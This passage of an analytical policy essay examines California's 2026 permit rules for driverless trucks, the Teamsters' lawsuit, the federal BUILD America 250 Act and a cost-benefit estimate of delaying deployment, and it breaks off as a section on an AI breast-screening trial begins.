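A company may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 test miles in other states, provided it gives the DMV a summary of that testing. Under the 2025 proposal, the summary had to cover collisions, hard braking and disengagements (when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over). Companies could also charge customers for the freight they carried during tests, which makes the testing requirement much cheaper to meet.

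Aurora expected each truck it ran for Werner to cover 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, ten trucks would drive 100,000 miles in about 16 days and 500,000 miles in about 12 weeks. If the DMV accepts out-of-state miles that a company drove before it applied, Aurora's supervised miles elsewhere already cover the 400,000 that may count towards the first gate, and it would still have to drive another 100,000 in California. Its 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026 might also cover the out-of-state part of the second gate, although an observer sat in the front seat for most of them. An experienced company would therefore need only weeks to drive the required miles, but the DMV's review of each application may well take longer.

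Each application must include a safety case, so someone outside the company reviews its argument before launch, which doesn't happen in Texas. A deployment application must offer evidence that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of a crash, a death or an injury, and explain why the evidence supports that claim. But during the rulemaking the DMV reduced the evidence it would ask to see. Under California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), a company must describe how its evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of the evidence, which "may be highly technical and voluminous". Reviewers can check whether the argument is coherent, but they will find it harder to notice a badly run blowout test if they never see its results.

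The department also dropped its plan to make companies list every route. Heavy trucks may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less only when travelling directly between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. This limit is meant to keep them out of residential neighbourhoods and away from schools.

Driverless trucks still may not carry oversized loads, bulk liquids, household removals or hazardous materials that need a warning placard. The DMV added the placard condition after companies pointed out that the earlier wording would have barred them from carrying ordinary cleaning products. Heavy vehicles may not carry the public, except for small buses that a public body or university helps to run.

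### Tools short of a ban

Under the 2018 rules the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it rarely did so. In August 2023 robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The department persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash to the DMV, and it never regained permission to run without a driver.

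The 2026 rules let the DMV take smaller steps, including cutting the size of a fleet, limiting its hours, confining it to certain roads or weather, or requiring a test driver or support worker in the vehicle under certain conditions. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show it has fixed the problem. So the DMV can require a human in a truck, as the Teamsters' bills would have done from the start, but only in response to a safety problem and until the company fixes it.

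How useful these powers are depends on how early the DMV learns of problems. Companies must now report every crash in the federal format, whatever permit they hold, as well as miles driven and each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a live lane. During testing, they must also report sharp braking on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more. The 2025 proposal would have kept disengagement reports and made them monthly. After companies objected, the DMV replaced them with reports of system failures that force a test driver to step in, arguing that routine, cautious takeovers revealed little about safety. The change probably removes many uninformative reports, but it also lets companies decide which takeovers count as failures, and the department may never learn of a takeover that prevented an ordinary driving mistake.

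Police can issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, but the Assembly committee's staff pointed out that the rules attach no specific penalty to the notice.

### What a million miles can show

Passing both gates takes a million miles of driving. Human-driven trucks in the United States are involved in about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, and in slightly fewer fatal crashes because some crashes kill more than one person. That is roughly 0.015 fatal crashes per million miles, so if 65 fleets of ordinary trucks each drove a million miles, about one of them would have a fatal crash.

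A million miles without a fatal crash provides almost no evidence about how deadly a driverless system is. By the formula in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, a system ten times as deadly as human drivers would have an 86% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, and one 46 times as deadly would have an even chance. At 95% confidence, such a record rules out only systems at least 200 times as deadly as human drivers.

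The permit system is better at measuring ordinary crashes. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, or 1.9 per million. Only the 500,000 driverless test miles count fully, because a test driver can prevent crashes in the other 500,000. Over those driverless miles, a fleet with average human drivers would have about one crash, and a system three times as crash-prone would have nearly three.

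Suppose the DMV refused deployment to any company with three or more crashes in the driverless stage. It would reject a fleet no worse than the human average about 7% of the time, and a system that crashes three times as often a little over half the time. These figures use crash rates for all vehicles on all roads. Trucks on interstates crash less often per mile, which would make the test even weaker. The actual rules set no crash limit. They require a set distance and leave the department to judge what happened during those miles.

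A million miles of testing is still useful because it would probably expose a system that hits things every few thousand miles, brakes for shadows or regularly stops in a traffic lane. The new reports on braking and stuck vehicles make those faults visible long before anyone dies. Proof that the trucks are safer than human drivers has to come from the much larger mileage after deployment. California's power to shrink a fleet may therefore prove more useful than its mileage requirement, because the state can use it as the evidence about deaths comes in.

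The public seems to want roughly this sort of screening. The Assembly committee cited a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, in which 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles.

### How jobs entered the record

California requires its agencies to estimate the economic effects of new rules. In the 2025 notice, the DMV concluded that its proposal was "unlikely to eliminate jobs in California" and might create some. It put the cost to companies at $5.8 million in the first year and $6.8 million a year after that, counting only the work of reporting data to the department. The DMV itself expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

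The finding on jobs can be defended for the first stage. A truck with a test driver aboard employs at least as many people as an ordinary truck, and a handful of driverless test trucks wouldn't displace many drivers in a state this size. But the finding can't be right about the whole process the rules start. The last permit lets companies run trucks without drivers, and one of the makers' main selling points is that freight will need fewer drivers. If the rules never eliminate a driver's job or a future vacancy, much of the promised saving will never appear.

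The DMV could have made a better argument, which is that if driverless fleets grow slowly enough, attrition could absorb the job losses as older drivers retire and companies hire fewer replacements. Supporting that argument would take estimates of how fast the fleets will grow and how many drivers leave each year, and the notice contains neither.

The notice also puts no figure on the benefits of driverless trucks, such as the deaths they might prevent or cheaper freight. The only benefit it mentions is the "assurance of safety" that a licensing process gives the public. The RAND analysts who planned bombing raids without a price for aircrew made a similar omission, but only on the cost side. The DMV left out both costs and benefits, except for the cost of paperwork.

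The rules also affect the driving work that remains. Companies may use remote drivers, who steer a truck from a distance, and remote assistants, who send guidance to a truck that is stuck. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same limits on hours as drivers in the cab. The DMV told the Assembly committee that it would accept a driving licence from another country, so the work could go overseas. Federal licensing rules for commercial drivers also apply and may make this harder for trucks. The labour agency might still have raised the issue if the DMV had been required to consult it.

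### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On 5 August 2026 Teamsters California sued the DMV and the state's finance department in Alameda County Superior Court. The suit's main argument is procedural. A California agency proposing a "major" regulation, meaning one with a large enough economic effect, must prepare a standardised regulatory impact assessment. The assessment estimates the jobs the rule would create and eliminate, and compares the rule with alternatives. The Teamsters (2026) put the threshold at $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year after implementation. The DMV's estimate was $5.8 million, and it prepared no assessment.

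The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, and almost $576 million including indirect effects, Riquelmy reported in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. These figures come from what self-driving companies would spend on buildings, trucks, test drivers and service technicians to enter the state, not from drivers' losses, which are the reason for the suit.

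The Teamsters are arguing that driverless trucks will bring a large amount of investment and new jobs to California, to force the state to study how many jobs the trucks will destroy. They can argue this because the threshold covers benefits as well as costs, so $288 million of new investment would trigger an assessment, as would $288 million of lost wages. Investment is also easier to show in the first year, because companies have to build depots and buy trucks before they can replace anyone.

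The $50 million test also fits a staged deployment poorly, because it covers only the first year and the permit stages push most job losses into later years. A rule that allowed thousands of driverless trucks at once might have exceeded $50 million in lost wages alone, while a more cautious rule with the same outcome a few years later can stay below that threshold.

The complaint says that the trucks have the potential "to eventually wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000" employed drivers in California. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's figure as around 400,000. Neither figure comes with a date, and both are upper limits that assume automation reaches nearly every driver, so they are little help in estimating job losses over the next five years.

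The union also argues that the DMV failed to consider the danger to motorists and presented a sweeping change as an amendment to its robotaxi rules. It wants the court to set the amended rules aside. A full win would presumably end the new reporting duties and enforcement powers along with the truck permits, unless the judge separated them. A narrower win would require the DMV to do the assessment and perhaps adopt the rules again. Either win would give the union time and an official estimate of job losses to use in bargaining and in the legislature. Neither would guarantee a human in the cab, because the DMV could still allow driverless trucks after finding that job losses would be large.

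The DMV and the finance department declined to comment when the union filed. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the union had grown by adapting to new technology and had now chosen an "obstructionist course". Whether that is fair matters little to the case, which is about what the DMV should have counted. On that question the union seems to have a good point. It's hard to see how opening the largest state's roads to a new freight industry could have no economic effect beyond the cost of filing reports. The $288 million depends on how much of the companies' spending would fall within the first year, which is harder to judge.

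The case was still pending in late August but had not stopped the permits. By 18 August the DMV had approved the first companies to test heavy trucks, including Aurora and Kodiak, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation".

Politics may settle the matter before the court does. According to the Teamsters, Xavier Becerra committed to reversing the truck rules as a candidate for governor in the November 2026 election. Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027 and will control the DMV. The department would still have to complete another formal rulemaking to restore the ban, though it could slow permit reviews in the meantime. The union has also cited a poll in which four in five California voters backed a law requiring a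 human safety operator in every self-driving truck. A third bill with that requirement could become law under a governor willing to sign it.

### The federal bill

Congress may take much of this authority away from California. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill to fund roads, bridges and transit, would create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles in interstate commerce. Sam Graves, the Republican chairman of the House transportation committee, and Rick Larsen, its senior Democrat, released the bill on 17 May 2026. The committee approved it five days later by 62 votes to 2, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

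The BUILD America 250 Act would replace the states' varying rules with national performance standards, which the Department of Transportation would have two years to finish, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. A manufacturer would have to take on a driver's current legal duties and demonstrate its system's abilities through a safety case. The bill would also settle the dispute over warning beacons. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the effect on the states more cautiously, writing that the bill would "potentially preempt at least some" of their rules.

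Federal preemption would threaten California's mileage requirements and any future state law requiring a human on board. Losing the power to require a human on board would matter more to the Teamsters. A federal standard built on safety cases might come close to California's system, but a union that had won a staffing rule in Sacramento would have to win it again in Washington. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026), a critical account from the left, attributes the preemption clause to months of industry lobbying.

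The bill would set up a workforce development programme to train workers in the trucking industry, with grants to begin within 12 months. This goes further than California's rules, which offer drivers nothing. It still falls well short of either vetoed bill, because a grant doesn't limit how fast companies replace drivers or make up the lost earnings of a 55-year-old who retrains for lower pay. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) reported in June that one truck driver had urged Congress to keep humans in the trucks instead.

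The full House never voted on the bill. In September Congress extended existing transport programmes to 11 December 2026. In the November elections Democrats won control of the House from January, and as many as a third of the transportation committee's seats may change hands, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Davis, who writes for Transportation For America, a group that wants to overhaul federal transport spending, thought the bill very unlikely to pass in the few working days left.

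The truck provisions may well survive even if the bill fails. Larsen, who is in line to chair the committee, wants to use the bill as the starting point for negotiations in 2027, and only two committee members voted against it. But a Democratic House is likely to be more receptive to the Teamsters, who could ask for a human operator requirement, or at least for states to keep the right to impose one, in return for supporting a national standard. Until Congress acts, a company that wants to send a driverless truck from Texas to Los Angeles must first satisfy California's DMV.

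## What a year's delay in driverless trucks would cost and save

California's DMV opened the state's roads to driverless trucks without estimating how many deaths they might prevent or how many drivers they might replace. Anyone willing to price both in dollars can put them into one sum. For a delay of one year it is:

value of delay = (layoffs avoided × loss per layoff) − (deaths not prevented × value per death) − freight savings forgone

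A positive sum favours waiting. Some of its terms are uncertain by a factor of five or more, so the sum is mostly useful for finding out which uncertainties matter.

A delay affects deaths and freight savings in the same way. Suppose driverless trucks would carry 10% of long-haul freight in their first year, 20% in their second, and so on up to 80%. If a regulator delays the rollout by a year, the trucks' share is 10 points lower in each of the first eight years, for a total of 80 points. The delay therefore forgoes one year of the trucks' full-scale effects, spread over the rollout. Layoffs work differently, because drivers retire and change jobs during the delay.

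### The deaths within reach

According to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026), 5,340 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2024. Seventy percent of them were in other vehicles, 17% were in the trucks, and most of the rest were pedestrians or cyclists. A quarter of the fatal crashes happened on interstates, where the driverless companies want to do most of their business. A quarter of the deaths would be about 1,335, but that count includes trucks as light as 10,000 pounds. Only 69% of the large trucks in fatal crashes were heavy trucks of the sort that Aurora automates. If the same share holds on interstates, about 920 people died there in crashes with heavy trucks.

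These numbers are small beside the 39,254 people who died on all American roads that year (Overdrive, *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, 2026). Advocates of automation often start from the larger figure. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, the economist Veronique de Rugy (2026) cites the 36,640 road deaths of 2025 alongside Waymo's record of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over some 220 million miles. Waymo's record comes from city streets, and trucks on interstates are involved in only about one road death in thirty, so delaying trucks alone must lead to far fewer deaths than robotaxi comparisons suggest.

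Not all of the 1,335 are preventable, since the truck driver isn't at fault in most crashes between a truck and a car. *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* (Black 2026), a Bloomberg column, draws on an analysis of federal data for trucks above 19,500 pounds. About 4,100 people died in crashes with those trucks in 2024. The truck driver was probably responsible for about 600 of the deaths, or 800 counting crashes that killed only the truck driver or pedestrians, which is 15–20% of the total. If the same share holds for the 920 deaths on interstates, truck drivers are probably responsible for 135 to 180 of them a year.

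Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, a study for the US transport department, reached a similar number by a different method. They began with the 885 people who died in 2017 in crashes involving one truck and no other vehicle, reasoning that the truck driver probably caused those crashes. They then counted only tractor-trailers (69%), long-haul work (29%) and crashes in which the driver was the critical factor (87%), which left 155 deaths a year that a fully automated long-haul fleet would avoid. Many of those 155 would be truck drivers, who are often the ones killed when a truck crashes alone, so on this estimate much of the safety gain goes to the occupation that loses the jobs.

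The true figure could be higher, because software that sees farther and never tires might also avoid some crashes that other people start. But in 21% of fatal two-vehicle crashes in 2024, the other vehicle hit the truck from behind, and better driving by the truck can't do much to prevent that. Preventing half of the 1,335 deaths, or about 670 a year, seems a reasonable upper estimate.

Deaths in large-truck crashes also rise and fall without automation. They fell by 138 between 2023 and 2024, almost as much as the drop of 155 that the transport department's researchers expected from automating every long-haul truck. Deaths in 2024 were still 58% higher than in 2009, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

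### What the government pays to prevent a death

The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures it updates yearly. The number comes largely from wages. Economists compare jobs that differ only in danger and measure how much more the riskier ones pay. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,420 a year for a job that raises their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they receive $14.2 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk.

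The U.S. Department of Transportation last reviewed the research in 2013, when it set the value of preventing one death at $9.1 million for 2012. It has since raised the figure with prices and with real incomes, because people who earn more will pay more to avoid the same risk. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) also tells analysts to test $5.2 million and $12.9 million, which would be about $8.1 million and $20.1 million today.

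The department values each prevented death at $14.2 million, whether the motorist is rich or poor. At that value, a year without the trucks costs $2.2 billion if they would have prevented 155 deaths and $9.5 billion if they would have prevented 670.

### From millions of drivers to a few hundred thousand

Estimates of the jobs at risk range from under 300,000 to more than four million, mostly because they count different drivers. The largest figures cover everyone who drives for a living. Waschik and colleagues cite one study that predicted at least four million lost jobs if automated vehicles of every kind spread rapidly, and another that predicted 1.3 to 2.3 million over 30 years. Neither figure is much help in estimating the jobs lost to trucks that can drive themselves only between freeway exits.

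Waschik and colleagues estimated that long-haul trucking alone accounts for about 528,000 jobs. They started with the 1.8 million people employed as heavy-truck drivers in 2017 and used a 2002 survey of trucks to estimate how many travelled more than 200 miles from base, which was 52% at trucking companies and 8% at firms that haul their own goods. The figure excludes self-employed drivers, a large group in American trucking. The sociologist Steve Viscelli (2018) counted only the long-distance jobs most vulnerable to automation and came to 294,000. The gap between the two estimates is partly due to disagreement about which loads a driverless truck can carry and partly due to old data. Viscelli also expected cheaper long-haul freight to create local delivery jobs that would offset some of the loss.

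Attrition can absorb some of the job losses without layoffs. About 10.5% of long-haul drivers leave the occupation each year, so companies have to lay people off only if automation removes jobs faster than that.

Waschik and colleagues tested this with a model of the whole US economy, in which industries compete for workers and capital and savings in one industry change prices in the others. Ten years after driverless trucks become available, they make up 19% of new long-haul trucks if adoption is slow, 48% if it is medium and 75% if it is fast. Trucks stay in long-haul work for about nine years, so the fleet changes more gradually than sales do. The researchers assumed that people would keep nearly a fifth of the work, such as hauling hazardous or very valuable loads.

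Nobody is laid off on the slow and medium paths. On the fast path, layoffs start after the ninth year, when about half the fleet has converted, and continue for five years. They peak at about 11,000 in one year, or 1.7% of the long-haul workforce.

The result depends on drivers continuing to quit at the usual rate. Drivers quit partly because they can find other work or return to driving later, so they might stay if companies stopped hiring. Waschik and colleagues expected laid-off long-haul drivers to move into short-haul work, where about 133,500 drivers leave each year. But short routes are being automated too. Black rode eight miles between two stores in Denison, Texas, in a box truck built by the startup Gatik, with nobody behind the wheel.

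In the slides for *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), two of the U.S. Department of Transportation's own researchers describe the study's understanding of the technology as five to six years old and ask how the recent slump in freight will affect automation. In the original study, halving the economy's growth rate raised peak layoffs only from about 11,300 to 12,300. A deep recession could do more damage than slow growth, since hiring would collapse just as the trucks arrived.

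Current production of driverless trucks is well below even the slow path. The American long-haul fleet had about 587,000 tractors in the study's base year, and replacing them every nine years takes about 65,000 new ones a year. The factory that fits Aurora's self-driving equipment was due to reach a rate of 1,000 a year.

### What a layoff costs in pay

Laid-off workers lose much more than the wages they miss while unemployed. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who had been with their employer for at least three years. They counted a man as displaced if he left a firm of 50 or more people while it was permanently cutting at least 30% of its staff. They compared the displaced men's earnings over the next 20 years with those of similar men who kept their jobs.

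The average loss was 1.71 years of previous earnings, after discounting future pay at 5% a year. The loss was 1.06 years for men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 5%, and 2.82 years when it was 8% or more. Ten to twenty years after a layoff in a recession, earnings were still 15–20% lower than they would otherwise have been.

Employers may choose to lay off their weaker workers, which would exaggerate the estimated loss. Davis and von Wachter point to checks that found very similar results when comparing everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with everyone at stable firms. Using a different comparison group reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter.

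Truck drivers fit the study imperfectly. Many change employers too often to have three years' service, and drivers with short service usually lose less. But displaced workers who quickly found a stable job in their old industry did better than the rest, and a driver can't do that if the whole industry is replacing drivers. Average pay for heavy-truck drivers at trucking companies was $46,230 in 2017, or about $60,000 in 2025 prices. At that pay, the loss per layoff is about $64,000 in a strong job market and $169,000 in a bad one.

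### Layoffs also kill people

Losing a job also shortens lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the employment records of Pennsylvania men in the 1970s and 1980s to federal death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979 and then left during a mass layoff. These men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

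The men who lost the most pay also had the largest increases in mortality, which suggests that lasting financial problems caused part of the increase. Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect on men close to retirement. Pennsylvania's recession in the early 1980s was severe, and Davis and von Wachter describe the mortality estimates as a "very bad case scenario".

European studies mostly find that job loss raises mortality. *Does job loss shorten life?* (2009) reports that suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run among Swedish workers who lost their jobs. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* finds that for older Dutch men, losing a job when a firm closed raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. A Finnish study found no effect.

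Layoffs cause statistical deaths too. Some laid-off drivers die of heart attacks because they lost their jobs, but as with the motorists' deaths, nobody can say which ones.

If deaths following layoffs are valued at the same $14.2 million as road deaths, an extra 0.60 percentage points of risk is worth about $85,000 per layoff. The Pennsylvania figures give a higher cost. If a typical road victim would have lived another 40 years, each year of life is worth $355,000, and losing 1.5 years costs about $530,000. On these figures, between 27 and 40 layoffs take as many years of life as one road death.

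A layoff costs about $150,000 in lost pay and lost life combined if we use the evidence of smaller harm, and $700,000 if we use the evidence of larger harm. These totals slightly double-count the loss, because someone who dies early also stops earning.

### How much of this a delay would save

A one-year delay prevents few of these losses. Suppose 1,000 drivers would lose their jobs to automation in 2035, and a regulator pushes the date to 2036. In the meantime, about 105 of them retire or leave for other work. The freight still has to move, so their companies hire 105 replacements, and in 2036 they lay off 1,000 people, 105 of whom have held the job for less than a year. If these newcomers knew the job was temporary, they lose little, and the delay has avoided about 105 serious layoffs, but it has avoided fewer if they weren't told.

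Waiting therefore helps workers mainly through attrition, and one year of attrition prevents about a tenth of the layoffs. The transport department's fast path leads to at most 55,000 layoffs over five years, so a year's delay would avoid at most 5,800 of them. On the slow and medium paths, it would avoid none.

The freight savings come from the same model. By the thirtieth year, the gain to American households is about $40 billion a year on the fast path and $31 billion on the slow one, in 2019 prices. Safety accounts for roughly 5% of the gain, and removing it leaves $38 billion and $29 billion. The model assumes a single labour market in which displaced drivers find work at the going wage, so it leaves out the cost of layoffs, and subtracting that cost here does not count it twice.

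| | Assumptions that favour going ahead | Assumptions that favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs avoided | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Loss per layoff | $150,000 | $700,000 |
| Saved for workers | $0.9 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Deaths not prevented | 670 | 155 |
| Cost of those deaths | $9.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| **Value of delay, jobs and deaths only** | **−$8.6 billion** | **+$1.9 billion** |
| Freight savings forgone | $38 billion | $29 billion |
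| **Value of delay, everything** | **−$47 billion** | **−$27 billion** |

If only jobs and deaths are counted, a year's delay could do more good than harm or the reverse, depending on the assumptions. It does slightly more good if driverless trucks prevent only the crashes that truck drivers cause and layoffs are as harmful as they were in Pennsylvania. Once cheaper freight is counted too, delay does more harm than good. The public argument is mostly about safety and jobs, but by this reckoning the freight savings lost to a delay are worth several times as much as the effects on both combined.

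That gives some reason to doubt the freight estimate. Waschik and colleagues assumed that running trucks almost non-stop would cut their total cost of ownership by 45%, a figure from the consultancy McKinsey. They also assumed that the trucks would save 5% on fuel and that the equipment would cost an extra $100,000 per truck, falling to $50,000. All of these assumptions could be too optimistic. But on the assumptions that favour waiting, the $29 billion estimate would have to be about 15 times too high for a delay to save more than it cost.

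The table ignores the benefit to drivers of being laid off a year later, which is one more year of full pay. At a discount rate of 5%, that benefit is worth about 5% of the total loss from layoffs. Including it would raise the workers' line by about half but would not change any of the signs, and neither would using the low or high value of a statistical life. Discounting the whole sum would shrink every term by a roughly similar proportion, because the deaths, savings and layoffs all fall in the same decades. The pairing on the right deliberately favours drivers by combining layoffs from the fast path with freight savings from the slow one.

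Only a very sudden rollout would reverse the result. If companies could replace all 528,000 long-haul drivers at once, a year's warning would let about 55,500 leave through attrition. At $700,000 each, that would be worth $39 billion, more than the combined cost of the additional deaths and lost freight savings. Companies couldn't replace drivers that quickly, because factories would produce at most a few thousand driverless trucks a year.

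### The break-even, and trucks that are worse than people

Leaving freight aside, the break-even safety gain is the number of prevented deaths whose value equals the workers' loss. Using the lower estimate of what a layoff costs, it is about 60 deaths a year, under 5% of the deaths in truck crashes on interstates. Using the higher estimate, it is about 285, or 21%. If driverless trucks would prevent fewer deaths than the break-even number, safety alone doesn't justify hurrying their deployment.

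If the first driverless trucks are less safe than human drivers, the extra deaths are another reason to wait. Trucks that raised interstate deaths by 10% would kill about 134 more people a year at full scale, a cost of $1.9 billion. Counting only jobs and deaths, a year's delay would then be worth $2.8 billion under one set of assumptions about layoffs and $6 billion under the other.

Once freight savings are included, trucks that killed another 1,750 people a year would pass the cost-benefit test, even under the assumptions that favour waiting. The death rate on interstates would then be 2.3 times as high as it is now. Spread over 340 million Americans, 1,750 deaths is a yearly risk of about one in 194,000 each. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that risk is valued at $73 a person, less than the roughly $85 a person gained from cheaper freight. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes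 that everyone would accept the trade. The $14.2 million figure comes from workers who accepted a risk in return for pay. Motorists beside a dangerous truck never agreed to the risk, and the savings may not reach them. No regulator would license such a truck, and a company that sold one would soon go out of business.

The calculation also treats the trucks' safety as known, and the Texas mileage record shows that it isn't. Staged deployment greatly reduces the harm from a wrong estimate. Aurora's planned 200 trucks would drive about 45 million miles a year. Human drivers would be involved in about 0.7 deaths over that distance, and trucks ten times as deadly would be involved in about seven. That would be terrible and would surely end the programme, but the same error across every interstate would kill some 12,000 more people a year. Running day and night, 200 trucks would replace perhaps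 450 drivers, roughly as many as leave long-haul trucking every three days. Delaying the first few hundred trucks would therefore do almost nothing for drivers, and it would hold up the evidence needed to judge the next few thousand.

### The case against waiting for perfection

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles should be before regulators allow widespread public use. To study the effects of waiting, they compared 500 scenarios for how the vehicles might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

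The study reported in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* compared a permissive rule with stricter ones in each scenario. The permissive rule allows autonomous vehicles on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the stricter rules wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over 15 years the permissive rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years it saved more in every combination tested, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

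This result is partly true almost by definition. Vehicles that are 10% safer than human drivers prevent some deaths from their first day, so using them is better than not using them unless early use makes the future worse. The size of the benefit depends on how fast the vehicles improve. The RAND model assumes that they improve partly by being on the road, because driving more miles exposes them to more unusual situations, which leads to better software. Under that assumption, a strict rule both delays the vehicles and slows their improvement.

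An example with trucks shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose, unrealistically, that driverless trucks carry all interstate freight from the start. On public roads, they would be 10% safer than human drivers in the first year and improve in equal steps to 75% safer by the fifth. If developers could improve the trucks just as fast on test tracks and in simulation, holding them back until they were 75% safer would lead to about 1,800 more deaths over four years than deploying them immediately. If reaching 75% without public roads took until the fifteenth year, the same rule would lead to about 11,800 more deaths.

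Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that autonomous vehicles would improve rapidly without widespread deployment. Rapid improvement without it seems more plausible for trucks, since Aurora gathered most of its experience with a trained operator aboard. Developers can learn from supervised trucks on the same roads as driverless ones, though less completely, and a supervised truck still employs a driver.

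A second difficulty is that no regulator could apply the permissive rule. By the mileage formula that Kalra herself helped develop, distinguishing a truck that is 10% safer than human drivers from one that is 10% more dangerous takes far more driving than any company can do before launch. A regulator who tries to admit only trucks that are at least 10% safer will therefore sometimes admit trucks that are more dangerous.

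Kalra and Groves acknowledged the uncertainty. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool, lets people enter their own assumptions about performance and adoption and see how many deaths result. The technical documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), also raises the possibility of accepting a small risk early for a larger gain later, which would justify launching a truck slightly worse than human drivers if it improved quickly enough. But one bad crash could set back the whole industry, as a crash in San Francisco set back Cruise's robotaxis, and the later gains might never arrive. The model counts only road deaths and leaves out effects on jobs.

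### Giving drivers' losses extra weight

So far a dollar has counted the same whoever gains or loses it. Many economists think that it should count for more when it belongs to someone with less. A common method multiplies each person's gain or loss by a weight:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η sets how much extra weight the calculation gives to poorer people's gains and losses. Britain's Treasury uses 1.3, which makes a dollar lost by someone on half the reference income count about 2.5 times as much as a dollar lost by someone on the reference income.

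A long-haul driver earning $60,000 isn't poor by American standards, so the driver's income adds little weight to the loss. Its suddenness adds a bit more, because losing 30% of one's income at once hurts more than losing 1% thirty times, by between a fifth and two-fifths on the usual formulas. Neither adjustment is nearly enough to justify a year's delay. For that, a dollar of drivers' losses would have to count for nearly eight dollars of everyone else's on the assumptions that favour waiting, and about 55 on the assumptions that favour going ahead.

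Who receives the freight savings matters much more. In the transport department's model, competition passes them on to shoppers, most of whom earn about as much as drivers do. If they went to shareholders of trucking and software companies instead, each dollar saved would get much less weight than a dollar of drivers' pay. Motorists' lives should get the same extra weight as drivers' pay, since the department bases their value on ordinary wages. For the delay to break even, the weight on both would have to be about 15 times the weight on the freight savings. With η at 1.3, that happens when the people collecting the savings earn about eight times as much as the driver, or nearly $500,000 a year. If only a few companies sold working driverless systems, they might keep a good part of the savings for some years, though rivals would eventually cut into it.

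Giving layoffs extra weight changes nothing on the slow and medium paths, because those paths cause no layoffs. If the weight is meant to protect drivers, that is a reason to limit how many trucks companies can add each year once the fleet is large, which would keep job losses within the 10.5% of drivers who leave anyway. A year's pause at the start, when a few hundred trucks are on the road, would not protect them.

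## Breast screening: a trial before the rollout

Swedish researchers tested AI in breast screening with a randomised trial, in which chance alone decides who gets the new technology. Nobody has tested driverless trucks this way. The researchers enrolled more than 100,000 women, followed them for two years, and published the main result in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman took part.

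### Two readers, recall and interval cancers

Screening programmes invite healthy women to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every few years. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan. If the scan looks suspicious, they may discuss it at a consensus meeting and then recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Most women who are recalled do not have cancer. These false positives frighten people and use up clinic time.

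Double reading takes a lot of skilled work for each extra cancer it finds. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* estimated that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, which means reading nearly 2,300 women's scans for each one.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Interval cancers are often more advanced or aggressive than those found at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in 37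 (31%). More careful reading could not catch most interval cancers at screening, but a rise in their number would be a strong warning that a programme had begun to miss tumours.

### The Swedish trial

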